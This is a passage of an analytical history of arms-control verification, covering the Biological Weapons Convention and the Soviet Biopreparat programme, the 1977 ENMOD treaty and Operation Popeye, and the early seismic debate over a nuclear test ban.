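Article I allows parties to develop, make, acquire or keep microbes and toxins only in types and amounts justified by preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers call the test for agents a general purpose criterion, because the legality of a substance depends on what it is for. The article does not list forbidden germs, so the ban covers newly engineered organisms as well as those known in 1972. But the lack of numerical limits makes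 a breach harder to prove. A flask of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory, and the parties have not agreed on a maximum amount.

Article IV requires each party to take any measures needed to prohibit and prevent the activities banned by the convention on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974, but the United States did not make private possession of biological weapons a specific federal crime until 1990. Such laws help against terrorists and rogue scientists, but a government is unlikely to enforce them against its own secret programme.

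Article V requires the parties to consult one another but sets out no procedure. The parties later agreed that any of them could call a formal consultative meeting. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects over the island from an aircraft. The United States denied the charge, and the parties could not settle the matter at the meeting.

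A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". Russia made the only known complaint in October 2022, as part of its campaign over laboratories in Ukraine, and proposed that the Council set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. This was a reasonable outcome, since most governments thought the charge had no basis. But a party with a good case against a permanent member would also face a veto, and the United States was in that position in 1980.

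### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. By the early 1970s its biologists had fallen behind the West in genetics, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading member of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the government that molecular biology could produce better weapons. Around 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. It did make some civilian products, which gave it a legitimate reason to buy fermenters and hire microbiologists.

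Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director before he left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the organisation employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000. The programme also included military laboratories and a branch of the agriculture ministry that worked on diseases of crops and livestock. At Obolensk, near Moscow, scientists tried to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics. At Koltsovo in Siberia they worked on viruses, including smallpox. Alibek had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which he said could make about 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days of wartime production.

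Alibek gave 300 tons as the plant's planned wartime capacity, not as an existing stockpile. Other specialists dispute some of his claims, especially about how far the genetic work had succeeded. But the American researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas confirmed his overall account in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), using interviews and documents from other participants.

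It is still not clear why the Soviet Union, a depositary of the treaty, broke it on this scale. Alibek wrote that his superiors told him the Americans were cheating too, and that he believed them. Garthoff, the official who had worked on the orbital ban, later suggested that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false information about a secret American germ programme through double agents. Scholars disagree about how much this deception mattered, and the Soviet armed forces also wanted the weapons for their own reasons.

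American satellites photographed several of the sites, and intelligence analysts suspected some of them, but the photographs could not show what was growing in the fermenters.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now named Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them south over a ceramics factory and nearby houses. In the following weeks, people who had inhaled the spores developed fever and then severe breathing trouble. Sheep and cattle died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. The authorities vaccinated thousands of residents, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

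According to Alibek, the accident happened after a worker removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, the supervisor failed to record the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machines.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified 77 patients, at least 66 of whom died. Other accounts give 68 deaths. Soviet doctors had reported 64, and Alibek heard from a colleague that the number was 105. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because Meselson's team could check names against gravestones, interviews with families and a list of payments to the bereaved. Some doubt remains because the hospital records are missing.

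The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980, while the parties to the BWC were in Geneva for their first review conference, and then made its suspicions public. The Soviet government answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region. American officials asked for a meeting of experts and more data, and the Soviets refused. The United States did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation.

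The false explanation lasted more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it in detail in the United States, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found it credible. Meselson changed his mind because of tissue samples that two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had hidden from the KGB, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. His team then visited in 1992 and 1993 and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime. On a single day, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19.

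The 1979 anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk did not by itself prove a breach of Article I. Meselson's group estimated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram, and a laboratory may legally hold anthrax to test vaccines. An inspector in 1979 could have shown that the Soviet government was lying when it blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak, but would still have had to establish what the military was making, in what quantity and why.

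The best evidence on the programme's purpose came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990 and obtained visits to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors found equipment for testing aerosols and other signs of weapons work, which their hosts continued to deny. Alibek joined a Soviet return visit to the United States that December, saw abandoned buildings at the old American sites, and concluded that the United States had kept its promise.

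Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there. As Russia's president, he acknowledged in early 1992 that the offensive programme had continued after 1975, and banned it by decree in April. In an interview that May, he said the military had caused the outbreak. But Russia never let Western visitors into its main military biological laboratories, and its officials later went back to blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department accuses Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

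### What the treaty changed

The treaty probably gave the Soviet Union some diplomatic cover for its biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders could point to their signature when accused of violations, and Western governments that had praised the ban had little reason to look for them. Some critics think the treaty also encouraged the Soviet Union to cheat. The timing seems to support them, since the programme's great expansion began just as the United States destroyed its own weapons. But the United States had decided to do so in 1969, without a treaty, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand, including advances in genetics.

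The treaty clearly failed to stop a government willing to break it. Most of what outsiders learned about the Soviet programme came from an accident and from people who had left the programme. It is harder to judge whether the breach was militarily significant. Soviet plans to attack cities with plague or smallpox were horrifying, but the Soviet Union could already destroy those cities with nuclear missiles. Most of the people known to have died because of the programme were Soviet citizens.

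The ban mattered more after the secret Soviet weapons programme was exposed. Without it, the laboratories at Obolensk and Stepnogorsk would have been legal, because the Geneva Protocol does not forbid storing weapons. The convention also gave Britain and the United States grounds to tell Gorbachev that he was breaking a treaty his country had helped to write, and it gave Yeltsin grounds to close the programme as one of Russia's treaty obligations.

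In other countries the record is fairly good. Richard Guthrie, a longtime observer of the parties' meetings, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not spread as many people had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That may be too generous, because many armed forces had never wanted the weapons. The convention probably deserves more credit in countries whose scientists could easily have made them. After 1975, an officer there who proposed a germ weapon would usually also have been proposing to break the law.

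The convention did not deter every country that signed it. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a small secret programme from 1981 that supplied poisons and germs for killing opponents of apartheid. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

After that war, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any arms control treaty provides. They could go anywhere and demand any document, yet Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors made progress by tracing purchases through suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tons of material for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July that it had made biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after the official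 who had overseen its weapons programmes defected in August. A determined inspectorate could find evidence of a biological programme, but this took four years even in a defeated country.

### VEREX and the rejected protocol

The parties first tried to compensate for the lack of inspections in 1986, when they agreed to exchange annual declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The declarations are politically rather than legally binding, and for decades most parties did not file them regularly.

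In 1991 the convention's member states set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting data on trade in equipment, and watching sites from satellites and aircraft. Others required a visit, during which inspectors might interview staff, audit records, take samples, or leave instruments behind.

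The experts judged each measure by what it would reveal and miss, what it would cost, whether it would expose commercial secrets, and whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work. Sampling, for instance, could reveal a dangerous organism that a factory had not declared, but finding anthrax in a vaccine plant would prove little. Samples might also give away a company's valuable production strain. The group concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some, especially in combination, could increase confidence that parties were complying, though it did not promise that they would catch every violation.

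In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. It held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Under its 210-page draft, states would declare their most relevant facilities, a new international organisation would visit some of them routinely, and parties could request investigations of suspicious sites or outbreaks.

The United States rejected both the draft protocol and its whole approach on 25 July 2001, saying that the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger national security and commercial secrets. American drug companies had lobbied hard against routine visits. Russia, Iran and others also had objections, particularly over export controls, but the American decision ended the negotiation.

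The United States reasonably argued that the protocol would not have caught a careful violator. Visitors who gave advance notice would have seen a clean vaccine plant, and the British and Americans who toured Biopreparat in 1991 had a defector's account of what to look for. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would force a violator to keep a false story consistent across more sites and records, and that a right to investigate on short notice would add to the risk of exposure. The American argument also applied to the existing treaty, under which a violator faces much less risk.

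The United States also had secret biological projects. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small production plant from commercial parts, and planned to make a modified strain of anthrax, all for defensive purposes. Officials considered this work legal, but some outside lawyers disagreed, and an inspector might have asked difficult questions about it.

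In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that caused the protocol to fail. Following the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley adds that the technology made those disputes harder to settle because weapons work is difficult to distinguish from legitimate industry.

### The working group since 2022

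For the next 21 years the parties did not negotiate on verification. They held annual meetings on subjects such as laboratory security, and in 2006 created the small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. In December 2022 their ninth review conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. Its task, according to the United Nations, is to develop measures, including "possible legally-binding measures".

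The group decides by consensus, so any party can prevent an agreement. Its Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not get a final report. The parties' annual meeting followed and lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. The group then scheduled three more one-week sessions for February, August and December 2026.

Delegates began the August session by reviewing text they had already accepted informally, marked yellow in the draft, so that they could adopt it formally and turn it green. Several refused to confirm what they had accepted in private. Meyer ended the first day early and told them to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". The talks then moved into small groups and went better. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text. They can still withdraw their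 agreement to any part if the whole report fails.

The remaining issues are hard to settle, and the oldest dispute is about trade. Under Article X, parties promise to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful use, and many developing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these questions as still deeply contested after the August session. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that objected in the sessions before August. At the August session, the United States also slowed agreement on several points, including who may contribute to a fund for poorer countries.

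On verification, the draft would only create another working group, open to all parties, to discuss possible measures to detect and deter breaches. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in this part of the text. Dutch-led talks then produced a compromise based on the language of Article I, and almost all the items for the new group to discuss are now agreed. If the parties reached agreement in December, they would start a new negotiation about verification but would not yet have inspectors. They would also get the convention's first scientific advisory body and its first arrangement for assistance.

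As of early October 2026, the group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to the tenth review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether to use another forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covers investigations of use and has no dispute like the one over Article X.

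### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol. NTI welcomed the attention of a head of state and the idea of using new technology. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the parties to spend less time analysing the details and use the political opening.

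Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and The Trench found no plan from the White House or the State Department. The Trench also repeats an unconfirmed rumour in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had asked for the passage late in the drafting. This would explain the lack of preparation and why Trump blamed "reckless experiments" for the Covid-19 pandemic.

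The fullest official explanation came on 15 December 2025, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He said that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned possible verification measures in general terms, and his closing remarks on verification did not refer to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would test such a system and keep it trustworthy, the speakers avoided the question.

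Some of these uses are sensible. In Iraq, inspectors made progress by comparing purchases with plausible civilian needs, and software could do this for far more countries and products. VEREX had already listed publications and trade data among its possible measures. But software can only analyse the information it receives, and the convention does not require parties to supply any to a verification body. Biopreparat had legitimate products that could explain its purchases, and it could have declared only those products. If a system did flag a suspicious plant, other governments would still need a way to look inside. They would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data, and Russia or China would be unlikely to trust the United States to do this.

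The United States submitted no working paper on its proposal to the December 2025 session. When the August 2026 session opened, CBW Events recorded only one working paper, an Iranian text on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

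## The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention

Governments knew how to make the weapons that the BWC prohibits, but most of those that ENMOD prohibits, such as artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and steered hurricanes, were speculative. The main exception was rainmaking, which the United States had tried in secret in Southeast Asia. American officials chose the treaty's key phrase partly to keep small-scale rainmaking legal.

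### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh trail

By 1966 American bombing had failed to stop North Vietnam from moving men and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of roads and paths that ran mostly through Laos. Pentagon scientists proposed to make it rain there by releasing silver iodide or lead iodide from aircraft into suitable clouds, where moisture would collect around the particles and fall. Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, which draws on the transcript of a secret Senate hearing, reports that the scientists wanted to soften roads, start landslides, wash out river crossings and keep the ground soaked for longer than usual. They began trials over southern Laos in October 1966. Intelligence briefers claimed that the extra rain would cause civilians little or no additional hardship.

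The full campaign, Operation Popeye, began on 20 March 1967 and continued in every rainy season until 1972. Three C-130 transport planes and two F-4 fighters flew from a base in Thailand, making two sorties a day, according to *In Vietnam*, an air museum's page on the operation. Lethbridge News Now, a Canadian news site, reports a total of 2,602 flights and 47,409 seeding cartridges.

The campaign probably achieved little. Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015), a web page on the war, reports an intelligence estimate that seeding raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent, but also that scientists thought nobody could prove what caused the extra rain. The crews worked during the monsoon, when heavy rain was likely anyway. The rain also hindered American aircraft and friendly troops. *A Sleeping Giant*, a 2024 article on ENMOD by the legal scholar Jarose, calls the results of the rain-seeding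 trials negligible.

The public learned about the seeding from the press rather than from rainfall records. In March 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson reported that the Air Force had been making rain over the trail since 1967. Two members of Congress then spent ten months writing to the administration without success, according to Science for the People's 1973 article *Weather Modification and War*. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island also wrote to the administration. After three months the Pentagon's research director told him that the information was classified, and Pell published the whole correspondence. Two months later he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution against geophysical warfare and research on it.

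Seymour Hersh reported the story on the front page of the *New York Times* in July 1972. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that year that Anderson's "wild tales" were false, but in January 1974 the press obtained a private letter in which he admitted that his testimony was untrue. That March, Pell and Senator Clifford Case finally received a full account of the operation, at a briefing that Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes as top secret.

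### From Pell's resolution to the superpowers' drafts

In July 1973 the Senate passed a later version of Pell's resolution, which urged the government to seek a treaty against environmental warfare. The administration had already renounced the hostile use of climate modification in July 1972, even if the techniques later proved feasible, according to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*. It gave up little by doing so, because nobody knew how to change another country's climate on purpose.

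American expectations of such weapons had fallen over the previous decade. In a report published by the Office of the Historian, officials studying space policy in 1963 wrote that weather manipulation might "conceivably" become an important weapon as early as the 1970s. By early 1974, the Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* had found that the United States had no militarily useful way of altering the oceans, the land or the upper atmosphere. It called the state of the art "minimal" even for modifying rain and fog, where techniques were most advanced. According to the study, climate modification would have limited military use because nobody could predict the size of the effect and an enemy would probably notice the operation. The Pentagon's only working programmes cleared fog. The study still recommended further research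 in case another country made a breakthrough, and an annex described a comprehensive Soviet programme.

At their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss restraints on environmental warfare. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, set out three options for the American position:

| Option | Hostile uses it would ban | Main supporters |
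|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could also accept option 2 |
| 2 | Those with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 3 | All | State Department and ACDA |

No agency wanted to limit research, or the use of weather modification to protect troops from natural hazards.

Verification was one of the arguments for option 2. Guhin wrote that a ban on large effects would be verifiable "within reasonable limits of error", whereas a few rainmaking flights during a battle might escape detection. Vance had argued similarly about orbital bombs in 1967, saying that the United States needed to detect only violations large enough to matter. But option 2 also allowed rainmaking, the only kind of environmental warfare that the United States had practised.

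In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger warned President Ford that critics would accuse the United States of offering to ban "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". He had told President Nixon in another memorandum, in August 1974, that the military case for keeping rainmaking did "not appear very strong". He still recommended option 2 as an opening position for the talks, and expected that the government might later have to consider a wider ban. Ford approved it. The main attraction for the Pentagon was clearly the freedom to make rain and fog. Kissinger doubted that this freedom was worth much, so he probably gave more weight to the verification argument.

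The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, from 28 August 1974, show that the officials thought they were giving up little. When Kissinger asked what option 2 would prohibit, Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, answered that it would mostly cover things "that we don't know much about right now". Ingersoll thought the United States could at least create earthquakes. An ACDA official replied that it could not do so "unless the enemy moves onto the fault first". Kissinger concluded that the practical difference between a partial and a total ban was negligible. Research would continue under both, and he expected both superpowers to reconsider their promises in a major war.

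William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, could not understand why Moscow wanted an agreement. Kissinger guessed that the Soviets might have needed something to sign at the summit, feared American technology, or found something promising and wanted to stop the United States from following. He thought the last explanation was the least likely.

In August 1974, without waiting for the bilateral talks, the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to take up the subject. That autumn it presented a draft treaty much broader than the United States had in mind. The draft banned developing the techniques, preparing to use them and using them. Its list of forbidden effects included floods, soil erosion and the burning of vegetation, all of which armies had caused for centuries. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, also warned of holes in the ozone layer, melted ice caps and fields of sound that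 would disturb people's minds.

In December the General Assembly referred the matter to the disarmament committee in Geneva. American officials decided to answer with a narrower text, and on 21 August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Jarose finds that the wording was mainly American, and that the phrase about widespread, long-lasting or severe effects came from the Pentagon's position of 1974. It is unclear how the United States persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it. The final text does not ban development, probably because a ban on research would have been very hard to check. Ingersoll had told the August meeting that nobody could distinguish peaceful from military research in this field.

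### Widespread, long-lasting or severe

ICRC's *1976 ENMOD factsheet* (2026) sets out three conditions for a breach of ENMOD. A party must use an environmental modification technique for a hostile purpose, this must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party, and the effects must be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Article II defines such a technique as a way of changing the earth or outer space through the "deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The American delegate, Joseph Martin, explained that this excluded accidental damage, such as bomb craters, from ordinary weapons.

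Several delegations asked what "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe" meant. The Geneva committee recorded the answers in a set of understandings, which it sent to the General Assembly with the draft but kept out of the treaty.

| Term | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
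| Severe | Serious or significant harm to people, to a country's natural or economic resources, or to other assets, or major disruption of them |

ENMOD bans hostile environmental modification whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Any one of the three is enough, so the threshold is lower than it may sound. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, and a square with sides of 20 kilometres covers 400. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, also of 1977, has a similar phrase with "and" in place of "or", so it requires all three. Its drafters understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more. The Dutch delegate looked for hostile acts that ENMOD would still permit and found little beyond making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

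A further understanding lists effects that would always cross the threshold if a party caused them for hostile purposes. The list includes earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in weather patterns, with clouds and precipitation named specifically.

It is unclear whether the convention would prohibit a campaign like Operation Popeye. Suppose one party to ENMOD repeated the seeding of 1967–72 against another. The purpose would be hostile, and seeding clouds is plainly a deliberate manipulation of a natural process. The area would be large enough, because the flights covered far more than a few hundred square kilometres of Laos. Rain from one seeded cloud lasts a few hours at most, but crews flying from March to November to prolong the wet season would be trying to produce an effect lasting about a season. Landslides and broken river crossings might also count as severe, depending on the harm they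 did.

A breach would be hard to prove because it depends on the seeding's actual effect. If seeding added 30 per cent to the rainfall and this washed out roads, the campaign would probably be a breach. It would not be one if the seeding added almost nothing, whatever the attacker intended, because ENMOD does not ban failed attempts. The victim would have to show how much rain the seeding had added, which scientists could not settle for Operation Popeye.

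American officials read the threshold differently. Both of Kissinger's memoranda treated tactical rainmaking as legal under it. In March 1976, Martin gave earthquakes, tsunamis, climate modification and the steering or strengthening of hurricanes as examples of techniques the treaty would ban outright, but did not mention rain, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976). Under both readings, seeding clouds for a single day to turn one road to mud would be legal. But the American reading is hard to reconcile with the understandings when a campaign lasts six years, unless a government could persuade others to judge each flight separately.

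### Mexico's objection and the vote in the General Assembly

Mexico led the opposition to the threshold. Near the end of the 1976 session it submitted a working paper on the scope of the ban, as the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *CCD/PV.726* (1976) records. Mexico objected that a treaty banning environmental warfare only above a certain level implies that states may wage it below that level. No earlier treaty had set an acceptable level of environmental warfare, so in Mexico's view the new text could leave the law worse than before. The threshold also allowed an accused state to admit to cloud seeding but dispute the size of the area affected.

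The United States had already defended the threshold in March 1976, when Martin said it avoided the difficulties of applying the treaty to "essentially trivial issues". The examples of forbidden effects reminded the West German delegate of science fiction, and Sweden's Inga Thorsson said they made the threshold look higher than it was.

Mexico overstated its legal objection. A treaty does not permit an act merely by failing to ban it, and the ordinary laws of war still protect civilians from a small artificial flood. But the secret American papers of 1974 confirm that Mexico was right about the purpose of the threshold.

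The critics failed to remove the threshold but obtained other changes. According to an article in the State Department's *Bulletin*, held by the Ford Library, the revised text called for the fullest possible exchange of scientific information on peaceful uses, added a committee of experts to the compliance procedures, and provided for review conferences. Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and others had made their support conditional on these conferences because they hoped to use them to correct the treaty's shortcomings.

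On 10 December 1976 the General Assembly approved the convention by 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in Geneva on 18 May 1977 and entered into force on 5 October 1978. The US Senate, where the idea had started, approved it by 98 to 0 in November 1979. The convention now has 78 parties, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, well under half as many as the BWC. Mexico and France are among the states that never joined.

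Low membership weakens ENMOD more than it would most treaties, because ENMOD protects only its own parties. Some delegations wanted it to forbid environmental attacks on anyone, but the majority argued that states outside the treaty would then have no incentive to join. Well over a hundred states still have not joined, so the incentive does not seem to have been strong.

### The Committee of Experts and the Security Council

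Under the superpowers' 1975 drafts, a party that suspected a breach could consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council. Martin told the Geneva committee that these remedies were satisfactory, but other governments wanted a way to establish the facts first. Their request led to the Consultative Committee of Experts, which the State Department called an innovation in multilateral arms control.

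A government that suspected a neighbour of causing a long drought by tampering with the clouds could ask the UN Secretary-General to convene the committee. The Secretary-General or a representative would chair it, and the neighbour could also send an expert. The experts would probably compare rainfall with earlier years and ask for flight records, which the neighbour could refuse to hand over. The committee could not vote on who was right. It would send all the parties a summary of its findings that included every view put to it, so an accused state could always have its own explanation included.

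The complaining government could also go to the Security Council, with or without the committee's findings. If the Council found that the government had suffered harm, the other parties would have to help it. But any of the five permanent members could veto an investigation. Four of them are parties to ENMOD, including the states with the greatest ability to modify the environment on a large scale.

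The committee might be useful even though it cannot condemn anyone, because baseless suspicion is itself dangerous. According to the Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*, Gilbert Gude, one of the congressmen who had questioned the administration about Popeye, warned that people who feared secret weather attacks might blame an enemy for any unusual weather. If the committee's experts found that a drought was natural, they could prevent a quarrel. Nobody knows how well this would work, since there is no public record of any party convening the committee or taking a complaint under ENMOD to the Security Council.

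### Oil fires, herbicides and the review conferences

Thirty-five parties attended the first review conference, in Geneva in September 1984. The conference left the treaty's scope largely unchanged, though Italy's delegate said the understandings had virtually become part of the convention. The second conference, in September 1992, had an actual case to discuss.

In early 1991, Iraqi forces released large amounts of oil into the Persian Gulf and then set fire to hundreds of oil wells as they retreated from Kuwait. Argentina called this a "clear-cut example" of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other governments held similar views. But Iraq was not a party to ENMOD, so the treaty did not bind it. The Security Council instead declared Iraq liable for the damage under international law, and a UN commission later awarded compensation for environmental harm.

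Scholars disagreed about whether the fires would have been a breach if Iraq had been a party, and Jarose describes the main objections. The lawyer Laura Edgerton argued that Iraq had not manipulated natural processes because it had not tried to change the climate. Adam Roberts, a specialist in the laws of war, thought that ENMOD covered only damage by the forces of the environment, not damage to the environment. Jarose herself prefers Martin's 1976 test of whether the attacker intended the environmental effect. Under that test, burning wells to poison the air and land would count, while burning them to deny Kuwait its oil might not. An expert committee would have had much more trouble establishing Iraq's motive than measuring the smoke.

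The 1992 conference did agree that the hostile use of herbicides is a breach if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so crosses the threshold. The treaty then had 55 parties, and 32 delegations attended. They relied on an answer that Martin had given to a British question in 1976. The agreement partly filled a gap in the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had always said did not cover herbicides.

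The delegates could not agree about other simple methods, such as fire or flooding. Some governments thought the treaty covered any method, however basic. Others apparently saw it as a treaty about future technology, with herbicides as the single exception. Peggy Mason, the Canadian delegate, pointed out that this position made little sense. Attempts to remove or clarify the threshold also failed for lack of consensus, as they had during the original negotiations.

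No third conference has taken place. If ten years pass without one, the Secretary-General asks the parties whether they want to meet, and ten favourable replies are enough to convene one. When the Secretary-General asked in 2013, fewer than ten parties replied favourably, according to the *ENMOD Fact Sheet* (2016).

### Dams, reefs and solar geoengineering

Jarose argues that the neglected treaty could still be useful because it covers any deliberate change to the environment that meets the threshold, however simple the method. Her best support is the negotiating record. Canada's 1975 working paper listed landslides, river diversion and the burning of vegetation, and other delegations used it in their discussions. When South Korea later joined the treaty, it stated that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers counts as environmental modification.

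Jarose's strongest modern example is the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in June 2023. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the convention, and she puts the damaged area at 7,300 square kilometres. If Russia destroyed the dam on purpose, as Ukraine says and Russia denies, the flood would probably qualify as an environmental modification technique. Her case against China's artificial islands in the South China Sea is weaker. China was building bases, and the damage to the reefs looks more like a by-product of construction than the means of harming Vietnam, though Jarose argues that the loss of fish stocks could be enough. She accepts that the Security Council would not act because Russia and China have vetoes, but thinks governments could still use the treaty to put diplomatic pressure on them.

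The usual proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight warms the earth. In 2020 Jeffrey McGee, Kerryn Brent and two colleagues asked in a law journal whether ENMOD deserved a closer look as a way of governing it. Such a programme would easily fit Article II because it would deliberately manipulate the atmosphere. Its effects would extend far beyond several hundred square kilometres and last much longer than a season.

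ENMOD is hard to apply to geoengineering because it requires a hostile purpose. A government that cooled the planet to protect its own people, and disrupted another country's monsoon as a side effect, would not be waging environmental war. Article III expressly says that the convention does not hinder peaceful uses. The country that lost its rain could call the programme hostile, but would have to prove both that the harm was intended and that the programme caused the drought. It could convene the Committee of Experts without that proof, because any party may request a meeting about a problem in applying the treaty. Such a meeting may be the most practical thing ENMOD offers on geoengineering, provided the governments involved are parties and are willing to share their data.

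## The test ban and chemical disarmament, where states insisted on inspections

In the orbital, seabed, biological and environmental treaties, governments accepted bans that they could hardly inspect. Studying these treaties alone cannot show why, because it leaves out the bans that governments refused in the same period. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, and from the early 1970s until the end of the Cold War governments could not agree to give up chemical weapons. In both negotiations the main dispute, at least officially, was about inspections.

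### Earthquakes and explosions

Talks on a test ban began in 1955, a year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* calls verification "the central and most persistent barrier" to agreement. Soviet Premier Nikolai Bulganin told President Eisenhower in 1956 that a ban needed no controls because no state could explode a nuclear bomb without others recording it. Eisenhower replied that detection was certain only for the largest weapons.

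An explosion in the air produces sound, radio waves and radioactive debris that can be detected from a distance, and one in the ocean sends sound a long way through the water. But a bomb deep underground may release no debris, and then the only evidence at a distance is the shaking of the ground. The United States first contained a nuclear explosion underground in September 1957, with a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier. When scientists from eight countries met in Geneva the next summer to design a monitoring system, Rainier was still the only underground test they could study.

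Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain how the scientists hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes. Both produce P-waves, the fastest seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should move down first. But the ground is always trembling a little, and a weak P-wave often emerges from this noise so gradually that nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down.

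The Geneva scientists recommended about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. They expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors might have to investigate the rest. Data from American tests that October suggested that the network could do this only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions.

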